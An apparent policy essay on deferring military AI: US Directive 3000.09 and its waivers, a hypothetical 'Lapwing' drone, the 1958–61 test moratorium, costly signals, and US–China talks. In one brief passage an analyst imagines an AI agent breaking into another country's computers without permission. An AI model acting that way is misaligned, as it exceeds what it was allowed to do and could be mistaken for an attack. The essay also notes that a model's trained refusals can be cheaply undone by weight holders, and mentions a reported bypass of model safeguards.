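Lapwing's status under the directive would depend on what its makers designed it to do. If it could attack only a flotilla that an officer had picked out, it would be semi-autonomous and exempt, because the directive lists "a particular flotilla of enemy vessels" as an example of a specific target group. If it also had a mode for attacking any landing craft in the strait, it would need both reviews. The directive does not settle whether the officer's original choice would still cover a drone if the flotilla scattered before it arrived and it then searched for the boats one by one, perhaps among ferries. Just Security raises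 the same problem with a formation of tanks.

Some weapons are semi-autonomous only because their users restrict them. Anduril's Altius drone can reportedly carry out an entire attack on its own, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision. An American commander who wanted to remove the operator from that decision would first need approval under the directive, even if it only meant changing a software setting.

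The senior reviewers must also reassess an approved weapon if changes to its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or likely countermeasures take it outside what they approved. That might happen once in ten years for a missile, but if a drone's software changes every month, somebody has to decide every month whether the new version differs "substantially".

Several of the contested capabilities fall mostly outside the directive. It excludes cyber weapons, mines and unarmed aircraft, and Human Rights Watch (2023) observed that the directive does not bind the CIA, which has flown armed drones. Software that proposes targets is harder to classify. The directive covers only weapon systems, and a weapon that includes such software counts as only semi-autonomous as long as an operator selects the targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data and picks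 targets should itself count as a weapon system. That would bring systems like Maven, which officers already depend on, much closer to requiring the directive's review.

Any of the four officials who take part in the reviews can ask the deputy secretary of defence to waive them "in cases of urgent military need". The directive does not define urgency or limit how long a waiver lasts. A waiver removes the need for senior approval, but the separate requirements for testing and obeying the law of war remain.

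### Has the directive changed, and has anyone used it?

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which gave Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and told him to review it every year. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the deadline in early September. By the start of December there was no public sign of a new version, so the January 2023 text remains the best guide to the rules.

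NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, revealed that in April the Pentagon had approved, without telling the public, new doctrine on choosing targets. The doctrine foresees a shift from systems in which humans initiate actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems. It also warns against relying too much on AI and keeps commanders responsible for obeying the law. Doctrine of this kind does not exempt a weapon from senior review, but officers who write requirements can learn from it what to expect.

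Very little is known about how the reviews have worked. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that the Pentagon would not discuss the review of any particular weapon. Just Security knows of no report that the United States has authorised an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, and of no official statement that it hasn't. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg in June that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own. If that is true, the directive may have discouraged officers from proposing such weapons, or the weapons may not have been ready. No refusals have been published, so outsiders cannot tell whether senior review has ever delayed a weapon.

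### Orders to go faster

Directive 3000.09 is a policy, not a statute, so on a plain reading the waiver board in Hegseth's January AI strategy could set it aside. However, the directive has its own waiver procedure, and there is no public sign that the board has tried to set it aside.

The June memorandum tells agencies to make the most advanced commercial models broadly available "without delay" and to remove unnecessary barriers. But it also requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, and it orders standard testing methods and a test range, if Congress provides the money. Its rules for suppliers are much stricter. Contracts must ensure that no company can switch off or degrade a system the forces depend on, and agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, with exceptions of up to a year. Officials now have standing orders to replace any other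 supplier that refuses as Anthropic did. Nguyen and Horowitz note in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the memorandum makes the military chain of command accountable for AI and gives outside regulators no such role.

A later memorandum on weapons that shoot down drones shows how an official can speed up approval without abolishing any review. Hegseth signed it on 28 September, and *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he had reissued it by 10 November. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, lawyers should finish their reviews within 10 days of getting the information they need, and services may not repeat a safety review unless something important has changed. Commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using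 the weapon. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation, and if nobody answers within 30 days, the requester must notify Hegseth's front office.

These rules make refusing harder than agreeing. That is defensible for counter-drone weapons, because a base under attack may lose people while lawyers repeat each other's work. Many of these weapons probably fit the defensive exemption anyway. The rules would be a worse fit for software that ranks human targets, because a reviewer may need more than 10 days just to understand how it fails.

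Hegseth has also started to build an organisation with a reason to want autonomous weapons. On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star officer. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the command is due, under an internal schedule, to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027. Air Force bomber pilots and Navy submariners have long defended the weapons their careers depended on, and robotics specialists will presumably do the same. Supporters would answer that the command is meant to have this effect, because cheap drones have lacked an advocate to compete with those for ships and jets.

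The Pentagon's principles for responsible AI come from a 2021 memorandum and are not binding rules. The office that helps teams follow them had filled only three of its ten posts by February, and the Pentagon did not expect to fill the rest. In October the Government Accountability Office published a survey of officials working on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six officials had identified risks in using their systems in operations, four said their requirements did not match the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The sample was small, and some of the projects were at an early stage.

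The testing office lost most of its staff in 2025. That matters for Directive 3000.09 too, because the directive's reviewers rely on evidence that others gather. The office sets the standards for operational tests and sits on the working group that advises the reviewers.

### What Congress has asked to know

Congress's rules on autonomous weapons in its yearly defence authorisation acts have so far mostly required the Pentagon to report. The act for 2024 requires the defence secretary to tell the defence committees within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09. If Hegseth did revise it in September, those committees should have known by October. The act for 2025 requires the department to report periodically, until the end of 2029, on which lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed.

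A newer provision, reproduced in AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, adds to permanent law a requirement that the defence secretary notify legislators of waivers under the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. Otherwise, an official could use the "urgent military need" clause without any legislator finding out.

None of these provisions forbids an autonomous weapon, and they are weaker than the law that let Congress block production of the neutron bomb. A committee that learns of a waiver it dislikes has to persuade the rest of Congress to cut off funding, possibly after the weapon has reached the troops. The reports go to committees, so voters may never see them.

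The new command gives Congress a better chance to set conditions, as it did with binary shells, because setting up the command requires legislation. The Pentagon planned to consult Congress by the end of December on the powers it wants. But according to a memorandum from the officials in charge, if no legislation comes, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

### The decision to launch nuclear weapons

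The clearest limit on military AI is the one Biden and Xi affirmed in 2024, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States had made a similar commitment in 2022, but Russia has not joined them. The statement by Biden and Xi is not legally binding. It defines no terms and provides for no inspections, and neither country could easily check the other's command system.

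American law goes a little further. The defence authorisation act for 2025 makes it national policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the checking of messages from those in command and the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's order to use nuclear weapons. The provision uses the word "should" and sets no penalty.

In 2019, however, the American analysts Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed that the United States consider an automated system for responding to nuclear attack, because faster missiles might leave a president too little time to decide. A country whose leaders might die in the first minutes of an attack does have reason to make retaliation certain. But it can do this in other ways, such as with submarines that can fire back days later, without the risk that a software fault starts a war. Countries therefore give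 up unusually little by accepting the limit, which probably explains why rivals could agree on it.

A rule that a human must decide whether to use nuclear weapons leaves almost everything before that decision open to AI. AI could check satellite images for launches, combine them with radar data, estimate how many missiles were coming and list possible responses. A president would still decide, perhaps within minutes and based largely on the software's output. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to be much bigger. Better software might have caught the error before it reached him, but it might also have given him a high-confidence estimate with no obvious flaw, which he would have found harder to doubt.

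In October 2024, Biden issued NSM-25, a memorandum on AI and national security. Its accompanying framework barred agencies from using AI to remove humans from steps critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extended the rule towards early warning. Trump's memorandum of June 2026 cancelled NSM-25 and the guidance that went with it. The new memorandum's public text does not mention nuclear weapons, but the classified annex it called for may, and other Pentagon policies may still require human involvement.

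### Withholding models from others

In June 2026 the American government also used export controls to keep foreign users from two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order was temporary, and people disputed whether a reported way to bypass the models' safeguards justified it. It showed how easily a government can withhold this kind of technology, since officials only had to make one company refuse access and didn't have to recall weapons or close factories.

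As far as is publicly known, the government has not used the same power to restrain itself. Export controls govern what foreigners may receive and do not cover the Pentagon's own use of a model. In the same week, American officials addressed both the risks of AI and its use in national security. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order setting up a clearinghouse for AI and cybersecurity. Two days later Michael said he worried about models such as Mythos as "cyber weapons" and that companies had to be careful with them, according to Stassis (2026), in *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*. The next day the White House ordered wider use of the most advanced models in national security.

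A government can consistently restrict exports of an AI model while fielding it itself if officials think a dangerous tool is safer in their own hands. Governments have treated nuclear technology that way for eighty years. So a strict export order is poor evidence that a government is willing to wait. It may show that officials take the model's dangers seriously, and they may respond by wanting it sooner.

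### Rules in Japan and Britain

Japan stops some weapons earlier than the United States does. In June 2025, its defence ministry published guidelines for research and development of equipment that uses AI. Officials first classify each project as high or low risk, depending on how much the AI influences the use of destructive force. High-risk projects then go through a legal and policy review, followed by a technical review of matters such as reliability and whether operators can understand and control the system. The ministry will not develop fully autonomous lethal weapons that operate with no human involvement. Lapwing would probably have to change before Japanese engineers could start work on it.

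A halt at that stage is hard to reverse quickly. Japan also faces China and North Korea, which are both arming rapidly, and depends on its ally, the United States, which has ordered its own forces to adopt AI faster. The guidelines are the ministry's own, so a future minister could loosen them without changing the law.

British policy is closer to the American approach. Since 2022 the government has opposed weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human involvement", but it has declined to set one minimum level of control for every system. This lets the level of control differ between a ship shooting down missiles and a drone hunting for people in a town, but it also leaves the Ministry of Defence to decide what suits each context.

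Britain and Japan, like most countries, also have a treaty duty to check whether a new weapon would break international law before they adopt it. The United States has not ratified that treaty but reviews its weapons anyway. A legal review can stop a weapon that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, but not a lawful one that might alarm a neighbour or fail in bad weather.

### Two more years in Geneva

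Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, government experts had agreed on elements of possible rules but not on whether the rules should be binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026). Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement.

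They failed. The treaty has 128 members and decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that on 21 November the conference gave the experts two more years to draw up an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. António Guterres, the secretary-general, had wanted one finished by the end of 2026.

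Her optimism has some basis, because the experts now have a mandate to write a text. But the members did not agree to hold back any weapon in the meantime, and two years is a long time when Ukraine can now approve drones in weeks.

About 100 countries wanted binding rules on killer robots fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Campaigners blamed Russia most for obstructing the talks, according to *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report published by WFTV. All three opponents accepted two more years of work on a text that may never bind them. China has spoken in favour of a ban, but in a 2022 paper it limited the ban to weapons that have all of five features, including that nobody can stop them after launch and that they kill indiscriminately.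 Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so China could accept that ban and still field Lapwing.

Ukraine was among the countries that supported or would accept a new protocol, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). This is surprising because Ukraine relies so heavily on drones. It may expect the rules to permit the weapons it uses, or see little risk in supporting a text that Russia will block.

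Supporters of a treaty could leave the Geneva forum and negotiate somewhere no country has a veto. In October, 163 countries backed a resolution in a committee of the UN General Assembly that called for negotiations on an instrument. Canada and others took a similar route in 1996, after talks under the same convention had produced only partial limits on mines, and they had agreed the mine ban treaty within about a year. The United States, Russia and China never joined it. A treaty on autonomous weapons made the same way would probably leave out the countries with the largest programmes, and members bordering one of them would have to decide whether to stay in the treaty, as Finland and Poland did before they recently left the mine ban.

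## How can a rival tell that a government is waiting?

Suppose Lapwing's government decides to wait two years and tells the neighbour across the strait. The neighbour sees no Lapwings on the beaches in satellite photographs, but the photographs would look the same if the drones were in a warehouse an hour inland. If the coastal brigades already fly a version that needs an officer to approve each attack, the photographs are even less useful, because a software update could add the autonomous mode overnight. A neighbour that does not believe the government is waiting will probably build its own drones, so the government would have delayed its weapon without preventing an arms race.

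A similar problem arises in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a firm that can hide its progress for longer has more to gain by cheating. Governments also have a military reason for secrecy that the firms in the model lack. To prove that it has no Lapwings, the government must show the neighbour how thinly it defends its beaches, which would help anyone planning a landing, so some governments will prefer to leave the neighbour uncertain.

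### The test moratorium of 1958–61

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons for almost three years without a treaty. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, announced a halt in March 1958, when his scientists had just finished a series of tests and the Americans were about to start one. President Dwight Eisenhower went ahead with the American series. In August he offered to stop testing for a year from 31 October, when the three governments were to begin test-ban talks in Geneva, and to renew the pause each year if the talks made progress. The Soviets resumed testing before the talks began and did not stop until they had exploded two more bombs in the first days of November. Eisenhower said this released him from his promise, but he kept the pause anyway.

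Each side could detect some tests much better than others. An explosion in the atmosphere scatters radioactive debris that aircraft can collect far away, which is how the Americans discovered the Soviet bomb in 1949. A small underground explosion is harder to identify because it shakes the ground much as an earthquake does. Experts from both sides met in Geneva in the summer of 1958 and proposed a network of at least 160 control posts on land. They thought it could identify most underground explosions above five kilotons, a third of the power of the Hiroshima bomb, but nobody built it. Within months, American scientists concluded from their latest tests that the experts had been too optimistic. Albert Latter, a physicist at RAND, then calculated that exploding a bomb in a large enough cavern might weaken its signal by a factor of up to 300.

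Neither the American nor the Soviet government could secretly test a big bomb in the open, but either might have tested a small one underground without being detected. From January 1960, American scientists at Los Alamos secretly carried out about 35 experiments, each releasing less nuclear energy than a pound of TNT, to find out whether an accident could set off a warhead. Eisenhower's officials reasonably decided that these were not weapons tests, but a Soviet inspector might have disagreed.

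The pause held partly because both sides gave up little at first. Each had just finished a long series of tests and had results to study, and neither wanted to be blamed for bringing back fallout. On 29 December 1959 Eisenhower declared that the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice before doing so. Khrushchev promised that the Soviet Union would not test unless the West did. After that the moratorium rested on two separate statements, with no end date and no inspectors. France, which had promised nothing, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

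On 10 July 1961 Khrushchev told his weapons scientists that nuclear tests would resume that autumn. The Soviet government announced the decision at the end of August and exploded the first bomb on 1 September. By early November it had tested more than 50, including the largest ever built, at about 50 megatons. American intelligence had given President Kennedy no firm warning, because its instruments could detect a test only once the bomb exploded.

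The Americans lost some time by waiting. They tested underground again within two weeks, but not in the atmosphere until April 1962, partly because Kennedy hesitated and partly because the crews and equipment for large tests had dispersed. In a broadcast that March, Kennedy said he would never again offer "an uninspected moratorium" and that a free society could not keep its best scientists preparing for an experiment that might never happen. While testing was suspended, the designers of the warhead for Polaris, a submarine missile, had to add a mechanical safety device that they could not try out in a nuclear test, and it later proved unreliable.

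None of this changed the military balance much. The United States had run more than twice as many tests as the Soviet Union before the pause, and it still had far more warheads when the pause ended. Kennedy's complaint about readiness is more serious for a government that wants to defer a weapon, because the Soviets had kept the ability to resume quickly and the Americans had let part of theirs lapse. In 1963 the three governments signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty did not cover underground tests, which the governments still could not agree on how to check.

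### What an inspector would have to see

Fielding an AI system leaves no fallout for a rival to detect, which makes an agreement to delay harder to reach. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe offer a way to judge how much harder. They argue that nearly all technology has both military and civilian uses, and that this matters for arms control because it affects inspection. If the military and civilian versions look alike, inspectors must look closely to catch a violation. If the technology is also used throughout the armed forces and the economy, looking closely exposes secrets unrelated to the agreement. Governments find it hardest to agree when both are true, because a light inspection would miss cheating and a thorough one would reveal too much.

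Past agreements fit this reasoning fairly well. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, describe how the 1991 START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons let each side post inspectors around the clock at certain factories to search every vehicle and container big enough to hold an item the treaty limited. A long-range missile is large and has few civilian lookalikes, so the inspectors could ignore everything smaller. The Biological Weapons Convention had no such arrangement. The equipment that grows germs for a weapon can also grow them for a vaccine, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme until defectors exposed it. The United States later rejected a proposed system of checks, partly to protect its companies' secrets. Wasil and colleagues expect governments to accept openness about AI only in proportion to the danger they see.

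Inspectors could count Lapwing's airframes and launchers, but that wouldn't show the neighbour what the software will do. The same camera and chip can run software that waits for an officer's approval or software that doesn't, and a shipping company might use similar software to avoid collisions. To check, an inspector would need the code and the test results, which would also show the neighbour how to disguise a landing craft as a ferry. Offensive cyber agents are even harder to inspect, because a government that revealed which weaknesses they exploit could no longer use those weaknesses once the other side fixed them.

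A government that wants to reassure its neighbour might therefore do better to hold back the visible parts. It could finish Lapwing's software but build no launchers, or train no crews. An outsider can check for launchers and crews without reading code. As with any early halt, though, if the government changed its mind, the beaches would stay undefended for longer.

### Making a promise expensive to break

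If inspection can't show whether a government is waiting, the government can try to make its promise to wait believable without inspection. Patell and Guest examine how the United States might make a credible promise not to threaten its rivals' survival. That is a much broader promise than one to delay fielding AI, but their reasoning about what makes a promise credible still applies to the narrower one.

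They rely on the idea of a costly signal, an action that others believe because a hostile state would lose too much by taking it. Suppose Lapwing's government promises not to field the drone for two years. If the neighbour believes this and stays calm, the government gains 20, whatever its real intentions. Secretly fielding Lapwing and using it in a surprise attack would be worth another 30. These values, like the costs in the table, are invented.

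| What backs the promise | Government keeps it | Government breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Words alone | 20 | 50 |
| 15 spent at the start, whatever happens later | 5 | 35 |
| Public pledge, with 10 in lost trust if broken | 20 | 40 |
| Deposit of 40, returned only if the government keeps its promise | 20 | 10 |

The 15 spent at the start is a sunk cost. Lapwing's government might spend it by scrapping a finished batch of drones. An honest government would pay up to 20 for the neighbour's calm, and a dishonest one would pay up to 50 because it needs the calm to prepare its attack. Both would therefore spend the 15, so the neighbour can't tell from the spending which kind it faces. Patell and Guest find the same weakness in installment costs, which a government pays later whatever it does. If the government signed a ten-year lease on patrol boats to do Lapwing's job, it would owe the rent whether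 or not it secretly fielded the drone.

A public pledge is an example of tying hands, which means increasing the penalty for breaking a promise later. Here the penalty would have to be more than 30. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an enemy if the United States gained from it. They suggest giving Congress more say over a first strike and ending the exemptions that let the Pentagon tell only a few members about its most secret programmes. Lapwing's parliament could similarly pass a law requiring a public vote before anyone fields the drone. A government could still break that law, but it would have to deceive its own legislators as well as the neighbour.

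The deposit is a reducible cost, which the government bears at the outset and recovers by keeping its word. Patell and Guest propose that the United States put many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control, use them remotely, and lose them if it broke its promise. The chips could stay abroad indefinitely, so there would be no need to decide when to return them. But nobody knows how large the deposit should be, and a very powerful state might take it back by force. Lapwing's government could leave its launchers with a neutral country, which would give the neighbour some warning when they moved. But the government would need them back on the morning it was invaded, when the neutral country might be afraid to release them.

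A foreclosure guarantee would make breaking the promise impossible or extremely difficult. A permanent restriction would turn a deferral into a renunciation, so one that expired on an agreed date would suit better, if engineers could build it. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that chips able to enforce such limits may take several years to develop. Training a model to refuse certain tasks is easier, but anyone who holds the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can cheaply undo it. The government would also have to show that it had no other model hidden away and that the restricted one would not help build an unrestricted successor.

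### Future power and future leaders

The deposit works in the table because a surprise attack with Lapwing is worth only 30. Patell and Guest worry that with powerful enough AI, breaking the promise might be worth 3,000, more than any deposit a legislature would approve. They call this the power shift problem. A country that had grown enormously rich and strong might hardly notice losing a deposit that seems vast today, or care what other governments thought.

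The other difficulty, the type shift problem, is that intentions change. A deposit of 40 restrains a prime minister who values a surprise attack at 30, but not a successor who values it at 60. An election can bring in a leader with different intentions, and the same leader may become more ambitious as the chance of dominance gets closer. Such changes can come quickly. For example, Trump cancelled Biden's memorandum, which included American rules on AI in nuclear decisions, 20 months after Biden issued it.

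For most of the military AI now in dispute, the power shift problem is smaller than in the extreme case. Better drones or targeting software would give a state an advantage worth roughly the 30 in the example, so a law and a modest deposit might be enough. A change of leaders is as much of a problem for a modest weapon as for an overwhelming one, and perhaps more, because a new minister can end a minor deferral unnoticed.

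Patell and Guest reply that partial reassurance may be enough. A rival may doubt that overwhelming power is possible, that the United States will get it, or that the United States would use it to destroy other states, and each doubt lowers the danger the rival sees. Suppose Lapwing's neighbour puts the chance that the drone works at 50 percent and the chance that the government is secretly fielding it at 40 percent. It then sees a 20 percent chance of facing working drones. If it would start its own programme only when that chance exceeded 15 percent, lowering its suspicion of secret fielding from 40 to 25 percent would be enough, because the chance of facing working drones would fall to 12.5 percent. The reassurance also has to last only until the neighbour has better defences or something else changes.

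This is a good answer to the claim that imperfect promises are useless, but it assumes that a neighbour weighs probabilities. Defence planners often prepare for the worst case instead. An attempt at reassurance can even cause alarm. Patell and Guest warn that if the Pentagon revised Directive 3000.09 to show restraint, other governments might conclude that it had learned something new about what AI weapons can do.

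### How should a deferral end?

A rival deciding whether to trust a deferral will want to know when it ends. Finke (July 2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found none that specified when its purpose would be achieved and the whole treaty would end. Most only set rules for a member that wanted to leave early. The paper is about a cap on the computing power that countries may use to train an AI model, which limits development, not fielding, but a government deferring a weapon faces many of the same choices.

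A fixed date is the simplest way to end the wait, because everyone can tell when it arrives. It also helps the government keep the option open, since engineers and suppliers know how long they have to wait. However, they will use the time to get ready, and so will the neighbour's engineers and suppliers. Finke expects AI companies to prepare for the end of a cap in the same way, which could mean limiting the preparations too. People who want the cap lifted or kept would also know when to lobby.

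If the government deferred Lapwing because it doubted whether the drone could tell a ferry from a landing craft, ending the deferral when the drone passes a test fits that reason much better. But people will try to influence the test. An air force that wants the drone will push for conditions in which it can pass, and an opponent of the drone will ask for one more trial in heavier rain. Finke describes the same pressure from companies on one side and supporters of a cap on the other. A council of independent experts could decide, but a government might not accept its view of which risks matter most. The neighbour cannot see the results and may care little whether the drone spares ferries.

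If the end of a delay depends on what the rival does, the rival has a reason to hold back, provided it knows what to do. Congress made this clear in its condition on anti-satellite tests, but Carter did not when he appealed for Soviet restraint. Even a clear condition can be a bad bargain for the waiting government, because the neighbour may keep Lapwing out of service indefinitely by giving up something it never wanted. A third country can also upset the arrangement, as France did in 1960.

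Joint consent goes further and gives each side a veto. The veto reassures a nervous neighbour more than any other ending would, but it also makes this ending the hardest for the government to accept. The side that prefers the status quo has no reason to agree to a change. Finke expects a country to be more likely to break an agreement if it cannot leave when its own assessment changes.

The paper recommends combining several of these. Governments would set a fixed period and create an organisation at the start to work out the conditions under which AI development could safely continue. Those conditions would apply after the period ended. A member could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances by giving four months' notice. Finke chose four months because builders have completed a data centre for the most advanced AI in about that time, so members would have time to respond if a country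 outside the agreement started to catch up.

This leaves the hardest question, how much safety is enough, to an organisation that does not yet exist and may not agree in time. That is still better than no procedure, and the notice period could work for a single government with a single weapon. If Lapwing's owner promised four months' public notice before fielding, the neighbour would need to know only whether it had given notice, not what it intended. Eisenhower made a promise of this kind about nuclear tests in 1959, while the Soviet government gave about two days' notice before it resumed testing.

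### What the American–Chinese dialogue has produced

The United States and China have begun to talk about some of these problems, though not about postponing any weapon. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a dialogue between their governments on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. During Xi's visit to Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold the next round of talks in November, according to the Chinese account in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The Americans call the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue.

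Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, leads the American side in talks with China. On 10 November he said he expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in command of them, according to ChinaTechNews's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If officials agreed on how to test a model, they would have a shared way to decide when to stop delaying its fielding, but Bessent did not suggest this use.

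The incident channel needs a lot of work before it can carry useful warnings. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on, and find technical staff to do it. He thought one likely incident was an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country without anyone's permission. A quick call might stop the victim from treating such an accident as an attack. It would not reveal whether the other side had fielded a cyber agent, and Triolo expected the channel's survival to depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

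Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the US Commerce Department tightened controls on China's access to advanced chips. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". He also said in the interview that humans should be involved in any military decision made with AI.

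The stricter version would require a person to take part in every attack by every Lapwing. Under the looser one, an officer could order the defence of the coast and let the drones choose their own targets, and a single attack on a single boat might not count as major. No written statement from the talks includes the agreement, as VOA reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, so nobody can check its wording to see which version the two leaders meant. Both governments did publish the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi, though it covered only nuclear weapons. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted on 28 November that neither side had explained how the new understanding would work.

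Even the strict version would be a rule about use, so both armies could field whatever they liked as long as a human took part. Neither could see from outside whether the other had involved a human. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might be near the limit of what relations between the two countries would allow, because China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. He still saw some value in the talks because they could help each government learn what the other considers dangerous. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December, at the Group of 20 summit in Miami.

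## Do the weapons cases apply to AI?

Carter delayed the neutron bomb by withholding a component, and Congress delayed an anti-satellite missile by forbidding the Air Force to fire it at satellites. Keeping Claude out of targeting would have been harder, because military staff were already using the same software to summarise reports. Five properties of a capability largely determine whether a government can delay it as earlier governments delayed weapons.

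### Five properties that help or hinder delay

A government can delay a separate piece of equipment by not building or delivering it. But many military uses of AI are new uses of something the forces already own, so delaying one means telling thousands of people not to do something their computers allow. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* describes AI tools spreading through both office and operational systems until people treat them as normal. Once the tools have spread that far, a minister can't delay their use by postponing a single decision.

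The effects of a delay also depend on whether civilians have the capability. Companies will keep improving AI models whatever a defence ministry decides, and a rival can buy or copy many of them, so one government's delay does little to slow the technology. But civilian demand means a military loses less by waiting. The United States lost crews and equipment during the nuclear test moratorium because nobody else needed them, whereas an army that defers an AI system can later hire engineers who have kept working on AI at companies.

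A government can delay fielding a weapon whose design stays useful for decades. American scientists tested a neutron weapon in 1962, and Reagan still wanted one in 1981. But Emil Michael told Vincent and other reporters in September that the leading AI supplier changes every month and perhaps every week. If Lapwing's targeting software needs six months of testing and a better version appears every six months, a government that insists on fielding only the newest version, fully tested, will never field any. It has to accept an older version or test only what has changed. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, argue that the old practice of testing once and deploying forever is obsolete because models do many tasks and change constantly.

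Rivals find it easier to hold back together if each can see what the other has fielded, but outsiders can't see a software update. This matters less to a government that is delaying for its own reasons, such as doubts about reliability. Even then, its legislators may find it as hard as its rival does to tell whether it is still delaying.

If a government can resume a halted programme quickly, it gives up little by waiting but hardly reassures its rival. The Pentagon's experience suggests that even software cannot always resume at once. In March 2026 its chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start replacing Anthropic's products, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Scientific American explained that engineers have to remove each connection separately and that a new model must pass strict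 security reviews before it can be used on a classified system. Connecting a model to military data and teaching people how it fails take much longer than the few minutes needed to copy it.

The table applies the five properties to the contested capabilities. The times are rough estimates for a country that already has the technology.

| Capability | Separate object? | Do civilians have it? | Outdated within | Can outsiders see fielding? | Time to resume |
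|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | The vehicle is, the autonomous mode is not | Many of the parts and some of the software | Years for vehicles, months for software | The vehicle but not the mode | Months to build vehicles, hours to switch on the mode |
| Targeting decision support | No | The models but not the military data | Months | Hardly | Hours to lift a limit, months to reconnect a model |
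| AI in nuclear command | Partly, because the command system is closed | The models but not the command system | Years for the system, months for models | No | Probably years |
| Offensive cyber agents | No | Yes, with restrictions | Months, or sooner if the target fixes its flaws | Not until someone discovers an attack | Days |
| General-purpose models | No | Yes | Months | The public release but not the military use | Days on approved networks, months elsewhere |

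### Autonomous weapons and the missing part

Of the military uses of AI, autonomous weapons are the most like the older weapons cases, because a factory has to build the vehicle. A government could follow Carter's example by fielding Lapwing but holding back its autonomous mode, so that an officer has to approve each attack.

The comparison fails because Lapwing's missing part is much easier to add. The neutron components needed a production line, whereas Lapwing's autonomous mode needs only a software update. To make the delay as firm as Carter's, the government would have to withhold something physical, such as the processor that runs the onboard targeting software. Lapwing would then depend on a radio link to its operator, and an enemy could stop it by jamming the link. Resistance to jamming is one of the main reasons armies want autonomy, so the firmest delay would also sacrifice the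 most military value.

### Claude and Maven in the Iran campaign

It is already too late to delay fielding AI decision support for targeting. American forces were using Claude in the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, the day after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude. When Stanley spoke in March about replacing Anthropic's products, he meant products then in use in operations there.

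Officials have openly said that Maven, the larger system that included Claude, identified the most important targets and helped choose weapons for them, according to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reports that classified use of Maven rose 89 percent from one month to the next during the campaign. The Pentagon declined to give specific examples of what Maven had done.

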